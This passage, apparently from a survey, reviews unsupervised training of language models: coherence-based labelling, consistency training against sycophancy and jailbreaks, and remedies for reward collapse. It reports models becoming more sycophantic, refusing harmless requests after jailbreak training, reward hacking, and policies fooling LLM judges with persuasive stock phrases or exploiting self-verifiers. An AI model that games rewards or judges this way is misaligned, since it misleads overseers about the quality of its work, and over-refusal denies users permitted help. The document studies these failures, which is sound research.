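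The most coherent set of answers is the one most likely to be entirely correct, but it can contain fewer correct answers on average than another set. In the example, if the probabilities are right, guessing mayonnaise twice gets 30% of the individual choices right on average, while guessing mustard and ketchup gets 35%.

ICM's mutual predictability is closely related to coherence, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. An appendix to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* compares this to pseudo-likelihood, an approximation that statisticians use when a joint probability is too hard to compute. The difference matters when reversing every label gives an equally consistent set. Suppose the model gives the ordinary meaning of "harmful" a probability of 0.95 and the reversed meaning 0.05, and that either meaning determines every label. The ordinary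 labels take 0.07 bits to describe and the reversed ones 4.32. But mutual predictability is 0 for both, because the meaning in use can always be inferred from the other labels.

In practice, the search seems to avoid this problem. When Wen and colleagues started it with eight labels on TruthfulQA, all of them wrong, accuracy fell moderately but did not reverse. With so few starting labels, the model's own predictions could still correct them.

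### What the theory guarantees

According to Qiu and colleagues, ICM, bootstrapping and debates between copies of a model all approximately maximise coherence. They also prove that coherent answers generalise better. If a set of answers takes L bits to describe and the developer has checked N of them, accuracy on all the questions should differ from accuracy on the checked ones by at most about √(L/N), ignoring smaller terms. For a 100-bit description, the margin is 10 percentage points with 10,000 checked answers. With only 100, it is 100 points, which is wide enough to allow any accuracy.

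This guarantee depends on correct answers, which the unsupervised methods lack. Qiu and colleagues argue that the model's pretraining can take their place, but they present this as a conjecture. Another theorem shows that, of the models that could be used to measure description length, the one closest to the process that produced the true answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. This theorem compares only methods that favour short descriptions, so it doesn't show that favouring short descriptions is better than doing something else.

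Their experiments support the theory only in part. They repeatedly replaced a small language model's answers to GSM8K problems with new ones, using its other answers as examples in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best setting. But in preliminary runs, the process was unstable and sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers, which the researchers suspect are coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, which works like a KL penalty.

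### When is the shortest account true?

Qiu and colleagues reject the objection that maximising coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory. Pretraining covers a vast amount of text, so a false account that conflicts with well-known facts should take the model more bits to describe than a true one. They concede that whether this is enough to single out the truth remains an open question.

A simple calculation shows what determines whether coherence identifies the true labels. Suppose a set of labels could follow either the truth or popular belief, and the model initially gives the first pattern a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.5. Once it has recognised the pattern, it predicts each label with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the truth and 0.90 if they follow popular belief.

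| Number of questions | Bits for the true labels | Bits for the popular labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 16.2 |

With ten questions, popular belief has the shorter description because the model assigns it a higher probability at the start. With 100, the truth has the shorter description because each true label is easier to predict, and those savings add up to more than popular belief's initial advantage. More questions help only if the model predicts true answers better than popular ones. Otherwise, popular belief has the shorter description however many questions there are.

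Coherence can plausibly identify the true labels in school mathematics, because correct solutions follow rules that the model has seen many times, while mistakes vary. TruthfulQA is a harder test because many of its false answers are popular, and ICM's high score there is encouraging even if the consistency rule inflated it. But TruthfulQA's questions concern misconceptions that somebody has already identified, so the model may have read the corrections. The training text would contain no corrections for an error that nobody has noticed.

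For some questions, the labels treated as correct are people's opinions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. On Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced views on everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each of four models. The researchers conclude that pretrained models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. But Norm Bank's creators released it as a record of what participants thought, so the result could equally mean that ICM is good at recovering common opinion.

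Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements about the rights of different social groups, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms those rights, so the useless solution of labelling all 8,094 statements True is also the right answer and would give an error rate of zero.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not show whether a method has found the truth or another coherent pattern, such as popular belief. If popular belief is right on 95 out of 100 questions, labels that always match it will be 95% accurate. Only the other five questions can distinguish popular belief from the truth, and a developer who shares that belief will grade those five incorrectly.

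## Does consistency across differently worded prompts make a model better behaved?

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore a user's opinion, even if the developer doesn't know the correct answer. It has made ordinary models less sycophantic. But when researchers tried it on models that were already sycophantic, it usually made them worse.

### One question, with and without an opinion

Suppose a model answers 2 to "What is 8 − 2 × 3?" but often answers 18 if the user adds "I think it's 18". Researchers call the plain question the clean prompt and the version with the opinion the wrapped prompt. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which has three steps:

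1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its response y.
2. Pair that response with the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt.

The last step minimises the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning:

−Σ log π_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model answers 2 to the clean prompt 90% of the time, training on many of its responses to that prompt moves its rate of answering 2 to the wrapped prompt towards 90%. If it usually answers 18 to the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer 18 to both prompts.

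Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second method, activation consistency training (ACT). It compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its responses. The loss is the average, over layers and token positions, of

‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_initial(clean prompt)‖²

where h stands for the activations that pass from one layer to the next. The clean activations come from the model as it was before training, and they stay fixed. If the opinion comes first, both prompts end with the same question, and ACT compares the activations only over that shared ending. Early attempts to train on every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

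The researchers first checked whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the opinion seems to affect the answer through many layers.

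### Google's results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues at Google trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sycophancy experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with and without such suggestions.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and BCT didn't lower accuracy on the plain questions. On the two 27-billion-parameter models, BCT raised it by about two standard errors. Fine-tuning on older responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than BCT in nearly every comparison. This supports training on the model's own current responses, at least when the alternative is responses from a much weaker model.

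The second set of experiments tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. Here the clean prompt was the direct request, and the researchers kept only cases where the model refused it but complied with the disguised version. On the ClearHarm test, BCT cut the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The next table shows average percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two jailbreak tests and two tests of harmless requests.

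| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

The harmless requests looked harmful, so the drop would be smaller in ordinary use. There were only 191 of them, and the error ranges for ACT and BCT overlap. Still, a drop like this is easy to explain, since every target response in the jailbreak training was a refusal and a model could therefore lower its loss by refusing more often in general. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would solve this, but they didn't test it.

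### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT fixes its target responses before training starts. In May 2026, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argued that this leads models to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model responds to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that response. Training reduces the average of

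δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model answers 18 with probability 0.6 when the prompt includes the user's opinion, while the teacher, whose prompt leaves the opinion out, gives 18 a probability of 0.1. If each answer is one token, δ for 18 is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and training makes 18 less likely. The model gives the answer 2 a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.9, so δ is −0.81 and training makes 2 more likely. The average δ over the model's own answers is 0.75, and it reaches 0 only when the opinion no longer affects the model's answer probabilities.

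Across three models, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT. The two methods worked about equally well against ordinary jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. OPCT blocked about 99% of these attacks, but the paper gives three incompatible figures for BCT. According to the abstract, BCT blocked 87%. According to the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of the harmful behaviours, while according to the results section, its average success rate was about 5%. It is therefore unclear how much better OPCT is under attack.

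OPCT also preserved more of the models' abilities than BCT did. After BCT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. After BCT against sycophancy, it lost 15 to 35 points on the same tests, compared with at most about 7 for OPCT. But the jailbreak runs used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for OPCT, which may account for part of the damage. Google's experiments with BCT against sycophancy showed no such losses on MMLU, so the damage evidently depends on the model and the settings.

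### Models that already misbehave

In all these experiments, the clean prompt usually brought out good behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked what happens when the model itself has a bad habit. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 misaligned models, each with one of four traits:

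- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice.
- **Reward hacking** includes tricks such as writing code that only handles the known test cases.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions "ambiance".

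They then applied seven methods. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five produce pseudo-labels, which the misaligned model then learns from:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding generates responses in three different ways and lets a small ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
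- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its own response, then adds the score to the text it learns from.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which Africa and Mani found that the trait became less common. The figures for the five labelling methods come from subtracting the BCT and ACT runs from the totals.

| Trait | All seven methods | Five labelling methods | BCT | ACT |
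|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 71.9 | 64 | 95 | 95 |
| Reward hacking | 63.4 | 53 | 95 | 100 |
| Spurious correlation | 49.7 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Sycophancy | 24.7 | 25 | 35 | 10 |

The fall in reward hacking comes mostly from BCT and ACT, which lowered its rate by an average of 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points. The five labelling methods together reduced it in 72 of 135 runs, barely more than the half expected by chance. Two of them, diverse decoding and self-refinement, reduced it in about 74% of their runs, while the other three did so in only about 40%. The results therefore don't show that consistency training in general reduces reward hacking.

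The result for sycophancy is more uniform. All seven methods raised sycophancy more often than they lowered it, and ACT, one of the two best methods against reward hacking, raised it by 18.8 points on average. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat each run as independent even though the same misaligned model appears in several runs.

Consistency training also made the misaligned models comply more with harmful requests, as measured by StrongREJECT. Their average score rose from 0.003, close to the minimum of 0, to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking after training would have missed this increase.

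The largest models may also react differently. In single runs with two 70-billion-parameter models, the labelling methods eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking. Africa and Mani describe these results as exploratory.

### When selection amplifies a trait

Some methods sample k responses and keep the one with the highest score. According to Africa and Mani, this selection makes misaligned responses more common if the probability that a response is misaligned rises with its score, and a larger k makes them more common still. If that probability falls as the score rises, selection makes misaligned responses rarer.

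For example, suppose that half of a model's responses get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring responses are sycophantic but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. A single random response is sycophantic 40% of the time. With three samples, at least one scores high with probability 7/8, so the selected response is sycophantic with probability

7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.55.

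If the two percentages were swapped, selection would lower the rate from 40% to 25%. The score is a proxy reward, and its effect depends only on how it relates to the trait in the model's current responses.

In most cases, however, η was nearly flat. When the researchers grouped one model's responses by score, 47% to 56% of each group were reward hacks, so selecting by that score could not have changed the rate by more than 9 points. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, self-rewarding and self-confidence lowered reward hacking by 22 and 17 points even though the model generated only one response per prompt, which left nothing to select from.

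Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to distribution shift. The pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the misaligned model would normally write, and fine-tuning moves the model towards them. They define the size of the shift as the average of

KL(Q ‖ π_θ)

over the prompts, where Q is the distribution of pseudo-labels. A self-refined answer, for instance, comes from a prompt that asks for an improved version, so its style may differ from the model's usual one even if the method never rejects a response. A narrow habit could fade simply because it seldom appears in the new training text.

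They tested this with a control in which the model learned from its own single most predictable response to each prompt, with no scoring or rewriting. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by an average of 7.1 points. Emergent misalignment fell in 80%, but by only 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas self-confidence had raised it by 4.2 and self-refinement by 7.8. So learning from self-generated text seems enough to reduce reward hacking, while scoring or rewriting the text increases sycophancy.

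The second half of that explanation fits poorly with the flat curves. If scores are only weakly related to whether a response is misaligned, choosing by score shouldn't increase sycophancy, unless the relationship is stronger for sycophancy than for most traits. Africa and Mani acknowledge that their causal account is incomplete. They found the same pattern of effects when a separate reward model chose the responses, so the increase in sycophancy isn't specific to rewards a model computes from itself.

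The paper suggests more broadly that training for consistency strengthens stable behaviour and weakens brittle behaviour. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Responses from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, measured by KL divergence. But comparing two models only indirectly tests whether one model behaves the same way under different wordings. The suggestion also doesn't easily explain why emergent misalignment, which the paper defines as coherent and broad, fell more often than any other trait.

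### Which response does the model copy?

Google and the UK institute both used BCT and ACT but got opposite effects on sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answered clean prompts. Google's models usually gave non-sycophantic answers, so copying those answers spread good behaviour. The models that had been made sycophantic on purpose often showed the bad behaviour even in their answers to clean prompts.

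This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14 (it is 7). The clean prompt contains no proposed answer, so the response to it can't confirm a wrong one. That response could still include the praise that goes with confirming an answer, and training might teach the model to give the same praise in response to the wrapped prompt.

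Other results also suggest that the effect depends on the model's starting behaviour. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in versions that had also been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the pseudo-labels with responses from the original 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, reward hacking fell further. Responses from the stronger 70-billion-parameter version made the improvement smaller, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better source of responses.

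BCT therefore extends whatever the model does on clean prompts to other prompts, much as a majority vote reinforces the most common answer. If a developer has checked that the clean responses are good, this corrects the model on prompts where it would otherwise go wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts that the model had handled safely. That check adds outside information, even though it requires no answer key.

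OPCT can draw more of its training target from outside the model. In one experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a safety fact from a health or safety authority, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The model being trained saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes, and learned to respond as if it had also been given the fact. On this task, OPCT beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third.

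The developer must also decide which differences between prompts the model should ignore. In one of Africa and Mani's pairs, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser might still recommend a savings account, but the user's attitude to risk is relevant. A model that learned to give identical answers could also learn to ignore information it should use.

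### Vague answers are consistent too

Pres and colleagues propose training for helpfulness as well as consistency, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overly cautious answers. In the MSG example, a model could tell both users that opinions differ and that they should consult a doctor, and the two replies would match perfectly.

Fixed targets offer some protection against this. BCT, ACT and OPCT all train the model to match an earlier version of itself, so a vague answer to the wrapped prompt counts as an error if the clean answer was definite. The risk is greater when a trainer scores two responses against each other and both can change, because the model can become vague in both. Even with fixed targets, training on refusals can make a model too cautious, as happened in the jailbreak experiments.

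The most direct evidence on vagueness comes from politics. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, studied models that treat matching requests about the left and the right differently, for example by criticising Christianity at length but hedging about Islam. They tested models on 50 pairs of topics with two measures. Sentiment consistency is high when the two responses use similar framing and tone, and helpfulness consistency is high when the responses engage directly with the request. (The second measure is really average helpfulness, since a judge scores each response separately and a model that helped only one side would still get half marks.)

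Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each aim. On open questions such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", a judge model places the response on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A balanced response earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. The trainer multiplies this score by 3 if the response is substantive, by 1 if it is evasive and by 0 if it is unusable. A balanced but evasive response therefore earns 4 points, compared with 6 for a substantive response with a slight slant and 12 for one that is both balanced and substantive. On other prompts, the judge rewards helpfulness alone.

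After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model the researchers tested. The researchers used different judge models for training and evaluation. Qwen3-14B also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of even-handedness from Anthropic. This is good evidence that a model can become more balanced without becoming vaguer. But the judge and its examples come from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the method isn't a pure consistency reward. Any slant in those examples would shift what counts as balanced.

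Phan and colleagues also measured the trade-off that Pres and colleagues describe, but with a prompt instead of training. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its web interface. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, mainly because fully helpful answers became partly helpful ones. The researchers state that rewarding balance alone would also push a model towards hedging and refusal. However, they compared the untrained model with one trained with both rewards, so their results don't show how vague a model trained for balance alone would become.

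## Which remedies delay the failure, and which remove it?

In the political experiment, a model became more balanced without becoming vaguer because the trainers also rewarded helpfulness. Researchers have looked for similar ways to counter the collapse that majority-vote and certainty rewards cause. A remedy can limit how far training goes, make the useless solution score lower, or add information from outside the model.

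A good result after a few hundred steps is weak evidence that a remedy works, because a plain majority-vote reward can also do well for that long. The responses that boxed 0 in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* came from step 846. A fair test of a remedy has to continue past the point where the plain reward fails on the same model and problems.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* held out 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) with their correct answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so stopping at the peak on the held-out problems also kept accuracy on the competition tests near its best.

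Early stopping preserves the model's gains but can't add to them, so SRT on DAPO still fell short of training with correct answers. The held-out problems also need to resemble the ones the developer cares about. If the only questions with known answers are easy, accuracy on them may still be rising when accuracy on harder questions has begun to fall. In the SRT experiments, accuracy peaked at the same time across the test sets, but all of them were competition mathematics.

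### Holding the policy back

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the original model. When He and colleagues added one to majority-vote training, with a weight β of 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. They suggest that the penalty and the reward pull in opposite directions, so the policy swings between them.

The penalty may also have been too weak. In the earlier calculation with a fixed reference model, holding the majority answer to a probability of 0.90 required a β of 0.384, about 77 times the value used in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that a typical KL penalty fails, but it doesn't show that a stronger one would. A penalty that strong would also hold back correct answers, though.

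Other ways of keeping the policy's answers varied have the same drawback. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 kept majority-vote training stable for longer in He and colleagues' runs, but lowered its peak accuracy. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers to the same question, can prevent collapse if it is strong enough. In test-time training on free-form answers, Hwang and Hwang found that the strength needed was close to their theory's prediction. But the bonus rewards variety whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

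Freezing the labels is more effective. SRT became much more stable when the pseudo-labels came from the original model's votes and never changed. A policy that answers 1 to every question then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1, which removes the cause of that collapse instead of delaying it. However, the policy that earns the most reward now reproduces all the original model's votes, including the wrong ones, and these labels don't get corrected as the model improves.

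Leaving out hard problems also helps. The SRT researchers trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by how strongly its rollouts agreed. Selecting by agreement doesn't require an answer key, but it keeps questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

They trained for three passes and matched the accuracy reached by training on all of DAPO with correct answers. At the usual 16 problems per step, three passes take about 1,090 steps, well past the peak at 400 to 600 steps on the full dataset. The paper says in one place that this prevents reward hacking and in another that it delays it. The evidence better supports a delay, because training on the MATH problems, which are also easier than DAPO's, still collapsed, though only after about 1,500 steps.

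### Training on the test questions

In test-time training, a developer trains the model on the questions it has to answer, without using the correct answers. These question sets are often small, and training on small sets was stable in the dataset-size experiment. He et al. tried this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all 40 at every step. Both the vote reward and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. Training on the DAPO dataset with the same batch size produced the familiar rise and fall.

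*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 either. The researchers think that the model quickly settles on an answer to each problem, after which unanimous votes produce no further updates. However, training made the majority vote among 32 rollouts only slightly more accurate. The gain was larger on larger test sets, so a developer who wants more benefit has to move towards the dataset sizes at which collapse becomes a risk.

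Stability doesn't mean the answers are right. In the earlier experiment by He et al. on 32 problems, the majority answers were almost all wrong, but accuracy on other tests improved. They count this as further evidence that small sets are safe. But in test-time training, the developer wants answers to the training problems themselves, and on those the votes ended up entirely wrong.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on correct answers for training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with voting, but accuracy did not improve to match. Test-time training is therefore most useful when the model's votes are already mostly right, which the developer can't confirm from the votes.

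### Comparing more than one view

Another approach is to make the reward harder to earn. Co-rewarding has three versions, which take the labels for a question from the model's votes on a paraphrase, from a slowly updated teacher, or from the teacher's votes on the paraphrase. A model that answers 18 to one wording and 2 to the other no longer earns the full reward, but one that answers 0 to both still does. A model that answers 0 to every question also earns the full reward if the teacher has started doing the same.

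Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with several rewards. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 15.8 |
| Votes on a paraphrase | 81.2 | 93.7 | 15.1 |
| Votes by a slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 13.3 |

The clearest improvement over a majority vote is on GSM8K. The differences on MATH-500 are within the margin of error, and on AIME 2024 all three versions scored slightly lower. None of these results show whether the remedy resists collapse, because the model trained with a majority vote was still performing well.

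The paper's validation curves are more relevant, because they show at least some simpler rewards collapsing while Co-rewarding stays stable. For the teacher version, part of this stability may come from the training schedule. The teacher follows the policy quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and under the published formula it stops updating at the last planned step. Its labels are then fixed, much like SRT's stored labels. A longer run would stretch the schedule and let the teacher follow the policy for more steps, so stability in a short run may not carry over to a long one.

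### Combining agreement with certainty

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of how long a remedy lasts. It combines self-certainty with the cluster score, which rewards an answer according to how many rollouts gave it. A model can get a high cluster score by writing rambling text that always ends in the same answer, whereas self-certainty encourages short, predictable text. A model that games one reward in this way should lose some of the other.

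The researchers standardise each reward separately among the seven rollouts for a prompt, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then average the two results. The rewards have different scales, so adding them directly would let self-certainty dominate.

They also add a penalty called KL-Cov, which applies only to the 2% of tokens that do most to make the policy more certain. To find them, the trainer calculates for each token

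(log-probability − average log-probability) × (advantage − average advantage).

This is large when an already likely token appears in a highly rewarded rollout, or when an unlikely token appears in a poorly rewarded one. In both cases, an ordinary update would make the policy more certain. The penalty grows with the change in the token's probability since the trainer sampled the rollouts, so it slows changes to the policy without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

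Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems and tested it on GSM8K.

| Reward | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Peaked by about step 60, then fell towards zero |
| Cluster score | Fell from 71.8% to 0.0% between steps 120 and 140 |
| Both | Fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 |
| Both, with KL-Cov | Kept 88.9% of its peak accuracy at step 340 |

Combining the cluster score with self-certainty roughly doubled the time to collapse compared with the cluster score alone, but the model still ended up writing short templates. Once all seven rollouts agree, the cluster score no longer distinguishes between them, and only self-certainty affects the update. A short, confident template that always ends in the same answer therefore scores well on both rewards.

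With KL-Cov, training continued for 80 to 100 steps beyond that second collapse. By the end, the model had lost 11% of its peak accuracy, compared with 2% for one trained on correct answers, so a slow decline may already have begun. Larger models did better. A 3-billion-parameter model kept 95.2% of its peak accuracy after 340 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model was at its peak after 240, although training on self-certainty alone had reduced the accuracy of both to zero. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers claim only that KL-Cov helps models resist collapse.

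### Asking several models

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which replaces the model's own vote with one shared by several models. Suppose three models are asked "What is 8 − 2 × 3?" The first answers 18 with probability 0.9, the other two each answer 18 with probability 0.2, and all three otherwise answer 2. The average probability is 0.43 for 18 and 0.57 for 2, so 2 becomes the label even though the first model strongly favors 18.

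The reward also depends on how strongly the models agree:

r = (1 − α) × average share of the answer + α × (1 if it is the leading answer, otherwise 0)

Here α measures the ensemble's confidence in the leading answer. If α is that answer's share, 0.57, the answer 2 earns a reward of 0.81 and the answer 18 earns 0.19. The full method also adjusts α using token probabilities. Each model trains on a different part of the dataset, which helps keep the models different, and the developers merge them into one at the end.

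Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards to find out which errors matter most. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, and a wrong majority vote does both.

RLER improved on the best reward from a single model by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. Tan and colleagues also report that training remained stable as they added unlabelled data. These results don't establish how much longer an ensemble would last than a single model's vote before collapsing. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that most of its members make, and models with similar training are likely to share many mistakes.

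Yang and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards for majority voting in general reduce the reinforcement of existing mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Showing the judge a few correct answers

Using several models as judges did not prevent collapse in one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). The paper's method, RLME, prompts a judge with a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the logarithm of the probability that the judge answers yes as the reward. In the main experiments, the judge was the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Base.

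RLME raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly what training with correct answers achieved. When training continued far beyond this point, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which the judge tended to accept.

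Adding three frozen models to the panel made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the same tricks worked on most of the judges. With some frozen judges on their own, accuracy also peaked and then declined. Freezing a judge therefore offers less protection than fixing the labels, because persuasive wording can change a judge's verdict but not whether an answer matches a stored label.

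Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the correct answers for some of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1%. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% is roughly 75 answers.

They suggest that these prompts anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The use of logarithms may also explain why so few are enough. Suppose that a persuasive wrong solution raises the judge's probability of saying yes from 0.90 to 0.99, compared with a correct one. Its reward rises by ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095. If the judge has seen the correct answer, it might give a correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one only 0.001, a loss of ln(0.99/0.001), or 6.9. The average effect of the trick is then

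- with 10% of answers shown: 0.90 × 0.095 − 0.10 × 6.9 = −0.60
- with 1% of answers shown: 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 6.9 = +0.03.

With these invented numbers, the trick stops raising the average reward once the judge checks about 1.4% of the answers. Unlike GRPO, RLME doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these rare but large losses keep their full weight.

The answers work like random audits, since the model being trained can't see which prompts the judge has the answer to. That protection would weaken if only easy questions had known answers, because the model could learn to solve those honestly and use its persuasive phrases only on the hard ones. The experiment covers one fairly easy dataset, so it doesn't show whether 1% would be enough on other datasets.

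### A model that checks its own sums

He and colleagues also tested self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 2, 3 and 8 and a target of 2, one solution is 8 − 2 × 3. Checking a proposed solution takes one calculation, even though finding one can take many attempts.

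In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model received a second prompt to check the numbers and the result, then answer True or False. Both models reached higher accuracy with this method than with average log-probability as the reward.

The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. The researchers write that they used a program with access to the correct result "for reward score computation". But they also describe a separate self-verification reward as the one used in training, and they track how often it agreed with the program. If the program had supplied the reward, the two would always have agreed. So the researchers almost certainly used the model's own verdict as the reward and the program to measure that verdict's accuracy.

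He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, but the verdict depends on the model's state. In that respect, self-verification is closer to RLME's self-judging than to running code. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered to just above 0.5. He et al. interpret the drop as the policy trying to exploit the verifier.

A verifier that always answered True would also score above 0.5 once more than half the solutions were correct. But it would give every rollout the same reward and so produce no updates. The continued rise in true accuracy suggests that the verdicts still contained useful information.

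The result also depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. Countdown is a favourable case because the check is a few explicit steps. RLME's judge had to decide whether a whole solution was right, and it also worked well until training went on for much longer.

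### Checks outside the model

Running code and checking formal proofs give rewards that don't change with the policy. A program that prints 0 for every input fails any test that expects another result, however many rollouts agree on it. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. He and colleagues also mention symbolic integration, where a formula is hard to find but easy to test numerically at sampled points.

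They argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve, because a compiler checks sophisticated programs as reliably as simple ones. Their experiments don't test this claim. Even if a check always applies its rule correctly, a model can find solutions that satisfy the rule but miss its purpose.

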